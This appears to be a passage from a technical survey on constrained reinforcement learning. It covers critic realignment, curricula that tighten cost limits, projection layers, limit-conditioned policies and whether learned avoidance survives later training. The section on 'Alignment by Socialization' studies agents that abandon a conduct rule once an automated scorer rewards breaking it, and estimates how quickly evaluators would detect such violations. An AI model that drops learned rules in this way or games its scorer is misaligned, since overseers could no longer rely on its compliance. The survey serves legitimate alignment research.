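The other mismatch is in the multiplier. In BallCircle, the multiplier was about 1,500 at the end of pretraining, but fine-tuning needed only about 0.65. At a step size of 0.05, the standard update would take about 1,500 steps to bring it down, three times the length of the fine-tuning run. Starting the multiplier at zero instead led to many violations and slower learning.

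The gap may be smaller in a project that trains an agent with penalties and then imposes a limit. The 1,500 and the 0.65 come from different algorithms, but such a project could keep the same algorithm and reward scale. Ordinary penalty training also doesn't inflate the cost of unfamiliar actions. However, recorded violations could be just as scarce.

Marvel's first repair, Value Pre-Alignment, keeps the policy fixed and retrains both critics on the recorded data to predict the policy's reward and cost. The retraining drops the extra costs for unfamiliar actions and adds a small bonus to both estimates where the policy is uncertain. On recorded states and actions in BallCircle, the correlations rose to 0.83 for both reward and cost. In CarRun, they stayed near zero when the simulations began from random states and actions (−0.01 for reward and 0.13 for cost).

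Chen, Wei and colleagues prove a bound on the error that remains after retraining. The part inherited from the old critic is multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$ in each round, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ it halves in about 69 rounds. Another part depends on the data and doesn't shrink with more rounds. The bound also weights errors by how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action, so it allows large errors about violations if the policy almost never commits them.

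Marvel's second repair replaces the standard multiplier update with a version of the controller from Stooke and colleagues. This version reacts more strongly when the average cost is above the limit than when it is below. It also responds more strongly to rising costs when costs fluctuate. With fixed settings, the cost averaged close to the limit but often went well above it.

Neither the controller nor realigning the critics was enough alone. Without realigned critics, the controller did about as well as direct fine-tuning. With realigned critics and the standard update, the cost took much longer to fall. Even a good starting multiplier helped only partly when the critics were unaligned, so a designer who carries over the old penalty weight but leaves the critics unchanged may still have trouble.

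Both critics also needed realigning. In BallCircle, the final reward was 604 with the full method, 365 with only the reward critic realigned and 64 with only the cost critic realigned (the last two without the uncertainty bonus). When the researchers discarded the old critics and trained new ones on the recordings, the reward was 1.2 and the cost 51.0, so the inherited estimates, though badly wrong, were a better starting point than random ones.

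Work on tasks without constraints suggests using new experience for this step. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the first 25,000 of 300,000 online steps to train a new value function before fine-tuning. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an earlier method that recalibrates the old critic using only new data. A compliant policy would produce few violations during such a warm-up, so the cost critic might gain little from it.

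Marvel finished within the limit in every row of the table and earned the highest final reward in every row except BallRun. But it didn't prevent violations during training, and the cost in the last row was still 60.0 after a fifth of the run. When it started from a better pretrained policy in BallCircle, it finished slightly over the limit, at 20.9. The comparison with direct fine-tuning is a little uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about whether that baseline uses the new controller.

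### Keeping the old policy as a guide

Another option is to freeze the old policy and train a new one beside it, as *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) does for simulated robots that navigate by camera. The agent also learns a world model, a network that predicts the observations, rewards and costs that follow each action. At every step, both policies propose an action, and the agent is more likely to take the one with the better balance of estimated reward and cost.

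The first stage was again offline pretraining, already with a target of zero cost. It lasted one million training steps, and fine-tuning lasted another half million. The table gives averages over five seeds.

| Task | Reward before | Reward after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.7 | 21.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| PointButton1 | 14.7 | 18.1 | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| PointPush1 | 4.0 | 13.2 | 18.1 | 0.1 |
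| PointGoal2 | 8.1 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 0.23 |
| CarGoal2 | 10.1 | 14.5 | 1.6 | 0.07 |

Further training made these agents safer as well as more successful, unlike most of the directly fine-tuned policies in the Marvel study. Costs also fell in all five tasks for SafeDreamer, an earlier world-model method (from 17.8 to 0.12 in PointPush1, for example), so the frozen policy isn't the only reason. But when Cao and colleagues removed the frozen policy from their method, the transition to fine-tuning became less stable.

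Cao and colleagues found that pretraining on mostly safe recordings led to aggressive policies that often broke the constraints, while pretraining on mostly unsafe recordings led to overly cautious ones. They explain that a world model predicts the costs of a kind of behaviour poorly when it was trained on too little of it. A penalty stage that works well also produces mostly safe data, so anyone reusing that data may want to keep the violations from early in training.

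Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned a real robot arm's policy to reach targets past unfamiliar obstacles. In 20 tests per task, the violation rate fell from 50% to 20% on one task and from 60% to 20% on the other. During fine-tuning, the rate was still 40% on both, which might be unacceptable if each violation damages something.

Yu and colleagues build on both studies with a method for robot hands that tracks how much of the cost limit remains in each episode. Suppose the limit is 30 and the agent has already used 22, leaving 8. If the expected further cost is 6 for the old policy's action and 5.5 for the new policy's, the agent takes the old policy's action, because its cost is within the remaining 8 and at most 1 higher than the new policy's. If the old policy's action had an expected further cost of 10, the agent would take the new policy's action instead. The old policy stops contributing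 after 40% of training.

The new policy starts with fresh critics and learns from its own experience, so it avoids most of the inherited errors. On four simulated tasks, with three seeds each, it earned more reward than direct fine-tuning and five other baselines and kept the cost close to the limit. Yu and colleagues didn't compare it with Marvel or FOSP. Their first stage was also offline pretraining. They replaced the benchmark's yes-or-no cost with a continuous one, which gives a cost critic more to learn from when violations are rare.

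*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) adds a safety check during fine-tuning instead. If the predicted cost of an action is too high, a separate recovery policy takes over. This should reduce damage while the agent learns, but the trained policy may depend on the check, as the drone policies in the previous section depended on their filter.

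## Tightening the constraint in steps

Policies trained under a strict cost limit immediately after pretraining often lost the compliance they started with. An alternative is to lower the limit in small steps, so that each step starts from a policy that nearly meets the new limit.

Suppose a penalty stage produces an agent whose episodes have an average cost of 20, with a standard deviation of 5, and the final rule gives no reward for an episode with a cost above 5. If the costs follow a normal distribution, only about one episode in 740 gets a reward, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from. If the limit starts at 17.5 instead, 31% of episodes meet it. Training then makes lower-cost behaviour more common, and once the average cost has fallen to 17.5 with the same spread, a limit of 15 again leaves 31% of episodes with a reward. Five cuts of 2.5 bring the limit from 17.5 down to 5.

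The argument is weaker when the limit applies to the average cost. Every violation then adds to the penalty through the Lagrange multiplier, so the agent always has a signal to lower its cost. But standing still often has the lowest cost, and the agent may settle on it before it finds the task reward.

Small steps also matter less if the penalty stage worked. If 98% of a policy's episodes already meet the final limit, switching directly to that limit preserves nearly all of its reward.

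### A schedule and the ways it stalls

With a final limit of $d^*$, a generic schedule looks like this:

1. Measure the policy's average cost at the end of the penalty stage and set the first limit just below it.
2. Train under the current limit until both the return and the cost level off.
3. If the policy is within the limit, lower the limit by one step, but never below $d^*$, and go back to step 2.
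4. If the policy has levelled off above the limit, keep the limit where it is and increase exploration, or go back to the last limit the policy met.
5. Once the policy meets $d^*$, train until its behaviour is stable and measure its raw violation rate.

Steps 2 to 4 resemble a rule in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024). The rule compares the average return and cost over two consecutive windows of episodes and treats the policy as settled if neither has changed by more than 10%. If a settled policy is over the limit, the rule adds noise to its actions.

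A simpler schedule lowers the limit at a fixed rate, whatever the agent does. Shperberg and colleagues list three problems with this. The limit may move again before the agent has learned a stable policy, and the agent may settle on behaviour that breaks the final limit. The limit may also sit so far above the agent's actual cost that lowering it has no effect.

An adaptive rule can stall too, if its condition for moving on is never met. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, tried several such conditions for robots. In a task with a swimming fish, two of them never triggered because the agent's reward and training loss didn't reach the required values. For their main experiments, they used a condition based on whether the reward had stopped improving, because it needed no such target.

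The steps can also be too small. In the pseudocode from Shperberg and colleagues, each cut equals the gap between the current average cost and the final limit, divided by the number of episodes left. With an average cost of 60, a final limit of 20 and 1,000 episodes left, the new limit is 59.96. The limit can change only once per window, so if the agent's cost stayed right at the limit, most of the tightening would remain to be done near the end of training. In practice the limit can fall faster, because it follows the measured cost whenever the cost drops.

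None of these rules helps with a policy that has learned to stand still, because it meets every limit and the schedule can run to the end without the agent learning the task.

### Looser limits during training

Shperberg and colleagues study agents that must obey a limit in deployment but may exceed it in training, for instance in a simulator. They tried three fixed schedules for tightening the limit, as well as the adaptive one. If the limit starts at 100 and ends at 20, then halfway through the schedule it is 60 with linear tightening, about 50 with exponential and about 77 with cosine.

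Two small grid worlds show when loose limits help and when they do harm. On the first map, the agent has to cross at least five river tiles to reach its goal, and the limit is five. Agents trained under this limit from the start never left their starting position, whether they used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the algorithm from the 2017 paper, or PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Both algorithms found the crossing with any of the three fixed schedules.

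On the second map, the limit is one river tile, and the agent can walk around the water. Direct training and the adaptive schedule both found the dry route, but all the fixed schedules ended with a policy that broke the limit. The fixed schedules probably failed because loose limits first teach the agent to wade, and no small change to a wading route makes it a dry one. A penalty stage with too small a weight could cause the same problem, since it also rewards the agent for practising the wrong route.

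Shperberg and colleagues then trained a simulated car to push a box, reach a goal or press buttons among many hazards. Each run lasted 10 million steps, with the deployment limit in force for the last 500,000. They ran each setting with five random seeds. The table shows the increase in return over training under the deployment limit throughout, as a range across the three tasks.

| Schedule | PPO with multiplier | CPO |
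|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10% to 300% | 3% to 30% |
| Linear | 20% to 600% | 5% to 60% |
| Cosine | 20% to 400% | 10% to 40% |
| Adaptive | 40% to 900% | 15% to 80% |

The largest percentages probably reflect a very low return in the comparison runs. The schedules had little effect on final compliance. With or without a schedule, PPO agents met the deployment limit and CPO agents often exceeded it. Agents trained with a schedule did the task better but committed more violations during training.

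A fixed schedule lets designers budget for those violations when training on real equipment. Under a linear schedule, the average limit is halfway between the first and the last. If there is also a known bound on how far the algorithm exceeds a limit, designers can bound the total constraint cost incurred during training.

### Limits on every episode

Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, consider the stricter case from the start of this section, in which an episode earns nothing if its total cost exceeds the limit. Their schedule chooses the limit from the agent's recent attempts. Let $V_d$ be the average reward of those attempts if only the ones within limit $d$ count, and let $V_\infty$ be the average with no limit. The rule picks the smallest $d \ge d^*$ for which

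$$V_d \ge \min\{0.5,\; V_\infty\}.$$

If the agent completes a task in 80% of attempts, the limit is set so that half of all attempts complete the task within it. If the agent succeeds only 30% of the time, the limit is loose enough to include every successful attempt. The limit falls as the agent learns to succeed within tighter limits. Calculating it requires no attempts beyond those the agent has already made.

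When the agent never succeeds, both sides of the formula are zero at every limit, so the rule picks $d^*$. The paper describes this case as training without a limit, which is the opposite of what the formula gives. Under the formula, a rare success whose cost exceeded $d^*$ could go unrewarded.

Tzannetos and colleagues prove that tightening a limit in steps can greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. Their agent walks down a binary tree, choosing left or right at each of $H$ levels, and only the leftmost of the $2^H$ endpoints is within the final limit. A random agent that trains under that limit needs $2^H$ attempts on average to get one reward. With a schedule, the first limit admits only the half of the endpoints reached by going left at the first fork, so the agent learns to go left there. Under the next limit it learns to go left at the second fork, and so on. The number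 of attempts then grows only as $H^3$. For 20 levels, with a 5% chance of error at each stage, their formula gives about 12,400 attempts, compared with about a million without the schedule. For 12 levels, the depth they used in their experiments, it gives about 2,750, compared with 4,096.

The guarantee is modest, however. The proof allows an error probability of $2/(H+1)$ at each fork, so the final policy might reach the right endpoint only about 13% of the time. More attempts can reduce the error, and the number needed still grows as $H^3$.

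The theorem also requires the costs to increase from left to right. Not every tree can be rearranged to fit, although Tzannetos and colleagues state that any tree can. Suppose one first move leads to endpoints with costs 1 and 3, and the other to endpoints with costs 2 and 4. Swapping branches can't put these in order. A limit of 2 then allows one endpoint on each side, so the agent doesn't learn from it which first move to make. Gradual tightening works in their tree because each lower-cost route begins like the one before it, which was not true of the second river map.

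In experiments with the 12-level tree and two grid worlds with lava, agents trained with the adaptive schedule did better under the final limit than agents trained under that limit from the start or with random limits. A fixed exponential schedule worked well when every task had the same limit but was inconsistent when each task had its own.

Tzannetos and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on mathematical word problems. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and within a token limit. Tokens are the words or word fragments that a model produces. The limit for each problem was a percentage of the length of the original model's answer. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model running on a laptop, on a set of problems called SVAMP.

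| Training | Average tokens | Correct | Correct and within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 77% | 0% |
| None, prompt asks for the answer only | 104 | 60% | 9% |
| No limit | 121 | 91% | 0% |
| Final limit from the start | 5 | 61% | 61% |
| Adaptive schedule | 3 | 74% | 74% |

The schedule again improved accuracy more than compliance. Both models that trained towards the limit gave very short answers, and all their correct answers were within it, but the model that reached the limit gradually was right 13 percentage points more often. Both models seem to have learned to answer briefly rather than having their answers cut off in testing, since other models' answers ran to more than 100 tokens.

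An average of three tokens leaves no room for written reasoning, so this model had mostly learned to state the answer directly. On harder problems, models from the same study still wrote out a short calculation. The limit also lowered accuracy, as the model trained without one was correct 91% of the time.

### Penalties that rise near the limit

Another way to avoid a sudden change is to make the penalty itself gradual. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called IP3O, short for "incrementally penalized proximal policy optimization". The increments depend on the policy's estimated cost and not on time, so the method has no schedule. If $x$ is the cost minus the limit, the penalty is $\eta$ times

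$$P(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1) & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

Above the limit, this is the ordinary linear penalty on the excess. Below the limit, the penalty is negative, so the agent earns a small bonus for staying further below it. The bonus can't exceed $\alpha\eta$. This cap is meant to keep the agent from giving up on the task to collect the bonus.

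In the shortcut example with a limit of 0.25, the selected probability of taking the shortcut is $0.25 + \alpha \ln(4/\eta)$ for a weight $\eta$ above 4, as long as the result isn't negative. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 8$, the probability is 0.18 and the return is 6.72, below the best admissible return of 7. This contradicts a theorem stated by Hazra and colleagues, that any $\eta$ at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier leads to the constrained optimum. When $\eta$ is larger than the multiplier, the bonus pulls the policy inside the limit.

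A margin of this kind might help if the limit is later lowered, because the policy may already meet a slightly lower one. The average cost can't go below a limit of zero, so an outright ban leaves no margin and the formula reduces to the linear penalty.

On simulated running robots, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 kept the policy within the limit, while 0.1 gave higher reward but frequent violations. In two of three groups of benchmark tasks, IP3O had the fewest violations of the methods compared, and it was slightly behind the best in the third. Hazra and colleagues also tried several cost limits, and the method learned compliant policies at each, but they did not test whether a policy trained under one limit would stay within a lower one.

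### Soft penalties, then a hard projection layer

Wang, Fang and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Supervised Path Planning in Unstructured Environments via Global-Guided Differentiable Hard Constraint Projection*, replace penalties with a hard constraint in a single step. Their network plans a complete path for a simulated car among eight obstacles. It learns from a precomputed map that guides paths towards the goal rather than by reinforcement learning, but its sequence of soft and hard training is close to the one this report examines.

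During the first 400 passes through the training data, the network is penalised for paths that come too close to an obstacle, turn too sharply or leave too much space between points. It then trains for 40 more passes with a projection layer, which shifts the proposed path towards one that satisfies the constraints in at most 50 steps. In this stage, the earlier penalties are replaced by one on the distance between the proposed path and the corrected path, similar to the correction penalties used with safety filters.

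The first stage also prepares the network for the second. The projection layer rewrites each constraint $g \le 0$ as $g + s^2 = 0$, where $s^2$ measures how much room is left before the path breaks the constraint. The network learns to predict $s$ in the first stage, so the layer starts from a reasonable guess. The learning rate also drops tenfold at the switch.

In 20,000 test scenarios, the two-stage planner reached the goal without a collision 88.75% of the time, compared with 55.22% for a network trained only with penalties. The constraint is designed to be hard, but the layer that enforces it can run out of steps before it finds a valid path. Allowing 100 steps raised the success rate to 89.84%.

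Wang and colleagues also compared penalty weights. With penalties alone, success rose from 48.82% at a weight of 0.5 to 55.22% at 1.2, then fell to zero at 1.5, where paths ended an average of 19 metres short of the goal. They report hard-stage results only for the planner trained at a weight of 1.2, so it is unknown whether the projection layer would have made up for a weaker penalty, or whether further training could have enabled the planner trained at 1.5 to reach the goal.

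Two other tests are missing. One would add the projection layer to the penalty-trained network without further training, and the other would remove the layer from the finished planner. Without them, it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the layer's corrections and how much from what the network learned while the layer was active.

### Gradual against abrupt changes

Freitag and colleagues tested the speed of the transition directly. Their robots first learn a task and then also learn to do it in a certain way, for example with smoother movements or less effort. The reward is

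$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{task}} + w\,r_{\text{behaviour}},$$

where $w$ is zero in the first stage and rises to a chosen value in the second. The behavioural terms are soft objectives, so the second stage never imposes a hard constraint.

Learning the task first was usually better than training on the full reward from the start. In four robot-arm tasks with a final $w$ of 0.25, average success rose from 62.1% to 97.6%. In a mobile robot task, it rose from 52.4% to 65.8%. But when the final $w$ was 0.75, almost all the robot-arm agents failed, whether or not they had learned the task first.

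Freitag and colleagues compared changing $w$ from 0 to 0.5 instantly with changing it gradually over 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 steps. Performance was largely similar, although longer transitions tended to do slightly better. The timing of the switch didn't matter much either, provided the first stage had lasted long enough for the agent to learn the task.

They also tried discarding either the networks or the stored experience at the switch. Resetting the networks briefly destabilised training, and resetting the experience made the reward more variable. Final performance was similar in both cases. The test covered two tasks with two random seeds each, and $w$ rose slowly over 200,000 steps, so the agent had time to collect new experience while the reward was still close to the old one. A reset combined with an instant change might do more damage. Their method also stores the two rewards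 separately, so it can recalculate the reward for old experience whenever $w$ changes.

The table shows which comparisons the staged studies include.

| Method | Strict or full objective from the start | Abrupt change after easier training |
|---|---|---|
| Looser limits in training | Yes, with lower returns | No |
| Limits on every episode | Yes, with less success | Only in the language-model test, in effect |
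| Penalties, then projection | No | Yes, but without a gradual version |
| Task reward, then behaviour | Yes, usually with less success | Yes, with similar results |

Most of the evidence for gradual tightening comes from comparisons with agents trained under the strict limit from the start. These comparisons support an easier first stage, which a penalty stage may already provide, but they show little about how suddenly that stage should end. Wang and colleagues argue that training with the projection layer from scratch would be unstable, but they report no such run.

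The language-model test is an exception because the model could already solve 77% of the problems before fine-tuning, though never within the limit. Training it under the final limit from the start was therefore an abrupt switch from unconstrained to strict training, and it worked clearly worse than the schedule. In the robot tests, where the new objective still included the old one, the speed of the change made little difference. Small steps may matter most when the old behaviour would get no reward under the new rule. A policy from a successful penalty stage should be in a better position than that language model, but none of these studies compares gradual and abrupt changes from such a policy. Even a gradual start may not be enough. Freitag and colleagues mention an earlier three-stage reward curriculum for autonomous trucks that was largely ineffective.

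### Policies that take the limit as an input

Some policies don't need retraining when the limit changes, because the limit is one of their inputs. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) learns from recorded episodes to imitate the actions that led to a given total reward and cost. A user then sets a target for each. After every step, the system subtracts that step's reward and cost from the targets, so the policy always receives what remains.

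The two targets can conflict. If a user asks for a high reward at a very low cost, CDT cannot prioritise the cost. *GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds networks that estimate the best reward the recordings support within the limit, and the corresponding cost. The policy receives these estimates along with the user's targets.

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on 12 simulated tasks with five random seeds. The tight limits were 10%, 20% and 30% of each task's maximum cost, and the loose ones were 70%, 80% and 90%. The table gives averages for the eight tasks from one of the two benchmarks, with cost as a multiple of the limit.

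| Method | Reward, tight | Cost, tight | Reward, loose | Cost, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GAS | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Under tight limits, CDT exceeded the limit on average in eight of the 12 tasks, while GAS stayed within it in all 12. Each average covers three limits, so it could hide violations at the lowest one. CDT was often unsafe at limits below 30% of the maximum cost and too cautious at looser ones.

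These limits are tight compared with the worst possible behaviour, but not necessarily compared with the training data. Liu and colleagues note that most of the recorded steps had very low costs and rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how either policy would respond to a limit lower than any cost in the recordings.

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that adapt to new tasks without any change to their networks. The policy receives a history of its earlier attempts and a cost budget for the current episode. Training penalises only episodes that exceed the budget, and a single Lagrange multiplier rises or falls according to the worst episode. Moeini and colleagues report that a smaller budget makes the agent more conservative and a larger one more aggressive. Their tests on unfamiliar tasks move the goals and obstacles,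 which is a different challenge from meeting a budget smaller than any used in training.

Persistence means something different for these policies because one network holds both the cautious and the riskier behaviour, and the limit a user enters selects between them. Lowering the limit doesn't remove the riskier behaviour, and raising it again can bring that behaviour back without further training.

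## Whether learned avoidance survives once training stops rewarding it

Once a mask blocks a forbidden action, the policy no longer receives penalties for taking it. Further training can still raise that action's score through shared parameters, so the policy can lose its learned avoidance without ever breaking the rule.

Suppose the shortcut from the earlier example runs through a corridor, and the rule forbids it only while people are there. A strongly penalised policy takes the shortcut 2% of the time when the corridor is occupied. A mask then blocks the shortcut in the occupied corridor, while further training in the empty corridor raises its score there by 5. If the network's features for the two situations overlap by 0.8 (where 1 means identical), the shortcut's score in the occupied corridor rises by 0.8 × 5 = 4. If the other scores stay the same, the raw violation rate in the occupied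 corridor rises from 2% to 53%, while the mask keeps the observed rate at zero. With an overlap of 0.4, the raw rate rises to 13%.

The rate could also fall, because under the mask the agent keeps practising the detour in the occupied corridor, which raises the detour's score relative to the shortcut's. Both effects are inferred from how softmax networks learn. The experiments with masks and filters don't show which is stronger, because each one lacked a penalty stage, froze the policy at the switch or kept the enforcement in place to the end.

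Avoidance is harder to maintain if the penalty is removed but the violation remains possible. The shortcut then earns a reward of 10 and the detour 6, so training reinforces breaking the rule. Most of the evidence on forgetting comes from this case.

### A model that counts rewarded conduct

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a model from evolutionary economics to make precise predictions about forgetting. In the model, many copies of an agent face the same situation at once. Each copy either completes its task (the task action) or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task (the conduct action). The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that took the rewarded action multiply, and the rest disappear.

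If the environment rewards the task action 80% of the time, a single copy does best by always taking it. But if every copy does that, the whole population dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. When a share $f$ of the copies takes the task action and the environment rewards it with frequency $p$, the population's long-run growth rate is, apart from a constant,

$$p \log f + (1-p)\log(1-f).$$

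This is highest at $f = p$, so the population grows fastest when 80% of the copies take the task action.

Since designers rarely know $p$ in advance, the agents in the model estimate it by counting. They take the task action with probability

$$f = \frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + n},$$

where $n$ is the number of times the situation has arisen and $k$ is how often the environment rewarded the task action in it. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act as imaginary earlier observations and set the agent's initial leaning. With both at 1, an agent with no experience chooses each action half the time. After 100 exposures that all reward conduct, it breaks the rule with probability 1/102, or about 1%.

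Brennan and colleagues then move the agents to a "sandbox", where an automated scorer always rewards the task action. After $n_H$ exposures that rewarded conduct and $n$ in the sandbox, the violation probability is

$$f = \frac{\alpha + n}{\alpha + \beta + n_H + n}.$$

With equal constants, the probability of a violation reaches one half at $n = n_H$, so reversing the agents' usual behaviour takes as many exposures as they had in the first stage. An evaluator who checks one random copy at each exposure is likely to see a violation much sooner. After 100 exposures that rewarded conduct, the chances of catching a violation are 1/102, then 2/103, then 3/104, and by the twelfth check the evaluator is more likely than not to have seen one. For large $n_H$, the evaluator reaches even odds of having seen a violation after about $\sqrt{2 n_H \ln 2}$ exposures.

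| Memory | Exposures that rewarded conduct | Sandbox exposures until reversal | Sandbox exposures until a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every observation | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Keeps every observation | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Keeps every observation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Forgets | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Forgets | No limit | 7 | 5 |

The first violation comes even earlier in a large deployment. If the evaluator checks 100 copies at each exposure, a violation becomes likely by the fourth exposure, even if 1,000 previous exposures rewarded conduct.

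The forgetful learner in the last two rows moves its violation probability a tenth of the way towards 0 or 1 after each exposure. Seven sandbox exposures are enough to reverse its behaviour, however long it has practised good conduct. Forgetting also helps it recover quickly from a sandbox and adapt faster when the environment's rewards change. An agent that keeps every observation and starts in the sandbox needs about as many conduct exposures as it had sandbox exposures to undo what it learned there.

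Masking the task action would not preserve avoidance in a learner of this kind. The learner counts which action the environment rewarded, regardless of which one it took, so its preference would keep shifting toward the masked action for as long as the scorer rewarded only the task.

The shortcut example has a similar symmetry for an agent that learns by adjusting its scores. At penalty weight $w$, the push away from the shortcut is $(w-4)\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the probability of taking it. Without the penalty, the push back is $4p(1-p)$. On average, removing the penalty undoes $N$ updates of training in about $N(w-4)/4$ updates, which is $N/4$ at a weight of 5 and $3N$ at a weight of 16. A weight well above the threshold could make the avoidance last longer if the penalty is later removed.

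The agents in the table violate the rule early because they choose at random, in proportion to their estimates. Brennan and colleagues also consider copies that refuse a rewarded task and still keep half their offspring. The best policy is then to follow the rule every time, as long as the environment rewards the task action in no more than half of cases. After 100 exposures that rewarded conduct, an agent that applies this policy to its own estimate commits no violation in its first 100 sandbox exposures, whereas a violation by the randomising agent becomes likely after 12.

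### Replaying old experience

Brennan and colleagues tested the model's predictions on small neural networks in 144 simulated situations. Each situation had one number for how much was at stake for the task and another for how much was at stake for conduct. In the 60 situations with high stakes for conduct, the environment never rewarded the task action during the first stage.

Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward. Others used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an agent's own rewarded actions more likely. Each type trained either on the newest observation alone or with full replay, drawing on its entire history, and the number of updates was the same either way. Each situation came up about 139 times in the first stage and 21 times in the sandbox. The table gives violation probabilities for the 60 situations, averaged over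 five random seeds.

| Learner | Old experience | Violation probability in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the rewarded action | Not replayed | Above 0.97 after 3.5 exposures |
| Predicts the rewarded action | Replayed | 0.12 after 21 exposures |
| REINFORCE | Not replayed | 1.0 after 10 exposures |
| REINFORCE | Replayed | 0 after 21 exposures |
| Counting formula | All counted | 0.13 after 21 exposures |

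The REINFORCE network with replay probably did best because it learns to take whichever action its record favours. That record still favours the conduct action, with 139 observations for conduct and 21 for the task. On this reasoning, the network would switch if the sandbox continued long enough for the observations favouring the task to outweigh the others.

Replay also preserves unwanted behaviour learned earlier. When the sandbox came first, with about 14 exposures per situation, the prediction network with replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds in the human environment. Without replay, the rate fell below 10% within about 30 rounds.

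A project that switches from penalties to a mask could get the same protection by storing episodes from the penalty stage, with their costs, and continuing to train on them. The mask would have to be off for those updates, because otherwise the forbidden actions would again get no gradient. No experiment has tested this combination. PPO normally discards old experience, so it is closer to the networks without replay, but those networks were an extreme case because every update used only the latest observation.

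Replay gave much less protection when the task became more valuable. Brennan and colleagues took situations in which breaking the rule had never been worthwhile and raised the task's value to twice the highest used in training. The REINFORCE networks, which had always followed the rule within the trained range, broke it with probability 0.83 without replay and 0.69 with it. For the prediction networks, the probabilities were only 0.08 without replay and 0.09 with it. Adding an input that marked the forbidden region raised the probability from 0.08 to 0.43 for a prediction network without replay.

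### Learned avoidance or an outright ban

An agent that learns by counting becomes less likely to break a rule as it gains experience, but the probability never reaches zero. A ban removes the action altogether. Brennan and colleagues treat a ban as the extreme case of a strong initial belief. Raising $\beta$ gives the agent more imaginary observations in which the environment rewarded conduct, and an infinite $\beta$ is a ban. They also try an agent that starts 99% certain that the environment never rewards the task action.

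The table shows the gain from each option if the designer is right and the risk if the designer is wrong. In the last column, the environment actually rewards the task action 5% of the time, and an operator restores the population to 100 copies after each exposure unless no copies remain.

| Starting belief | Expected violations in 139 exposures, rule correct | Sandbox exposures until reversal / likely first violation, after 100 that rewarded conduct | Chance that the population survives 139 exposures, rule mistaken |
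|---|---|---|---|
| No leaning ($\beta = 1$) | 4.52 | 100 / 12 | 92% |
| $\beta = 100$ | 0.87 | 199 / 17 | 31% |
| $\beta = 10{,}000$ | 0.014 | 10,099 / 119 | 0.1% |
| 99% certain of the rule | 0.010 | 100 / 12 | 4% |
| Ban | 0 | Never / never | 0.1% |

The agent that starts 99% certain performs very well until the sandbox. It believes the rule has no exceptions, so a single rewarded violation disproves the rule, and from then on the agent learns as if it had started with no leaning. An agent with $\beta = 10{,}000$ is much harder to reverse, which also makes it slow to discover that a rule is mistaken.

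With a mistaken ban, the population lasts 20 exposures on average, because it dies out the first time the environment rewards the task action. The ban is this harmful only because copies that miss a reward leave no offspring. In the shortcut example, an agent with a mistaken ban loses 4 units of reward per episode but carries on.

Brennan and colleagues recommend a ban when the designer can be sure of the rule. Otherwise, they recommend learning that starts from a belief in the rule as strong as the designer's confidence in it. If the designer is unsure and a single violation would end the deployment, no option guarantees survival. The bans in their model are permanent, unlike a mask that a designer might later remove.

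These results depend on strong assumptions. All copies face the same rewarded action, the reward frequencies stay fixed within each stage, and the agent recognises each situation and learns which action the environment rewarded. The agent can't tamper with the scorer or choose a third option, such as asking for clarification. The counting formula treats every situation separately, so it can't represent the drift through shared parameters in the corridor example.

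Brennan and colleagues say that their experiments don't establish that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models. Their networks are small, and the training leaves out much of what happens when developers align a language model. They propose training an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) in both orders, with and without replay.

### A robot arm that stops training on cost

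According to Brennan and colleagues, learned behaviour lasts only if later environments also reward it or if something keeps later training from changing the policy. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas on a robot arm. The arm had to reach four targets, and the episode ended if either of its two active joints turned past a safety limit.

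The policy first trained under a cost limit in a simulation that randomised the joint dynamics and sensor noise. It then trained further on either the real arm or a more realistic simulation, for 100 episodes on each target in turn. In this second stage, some versions trained on both the cost and the reward, while others used only the reward. Half of each group also used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most in the first stage.

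Without the cost signal, the policies earned slightly more reward but learned to move too fast, overshoot the target and hit the joint limits. They didn't recover, and EWC did not prevent this. Policies that kept the cost signal stayed within the original limit on average and adapted to a limit one-tenth as large. They did so partly by slowing down near the target or not approaching it, which reduced their reward somewhat.

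Even with the cost signal, policies trained without EWC became too specialised in the current target and did worse on the others. Only the version with both EWC and the cost signal improved the combined reward and cost over all four targets, compared with the original policy, though it adapted more slowly. On a grasping task with the real arm, this version raised the success rate from 20% to 60% and eliminated collisions, but Josifovski and colleagues report no reward-only version for comparison.

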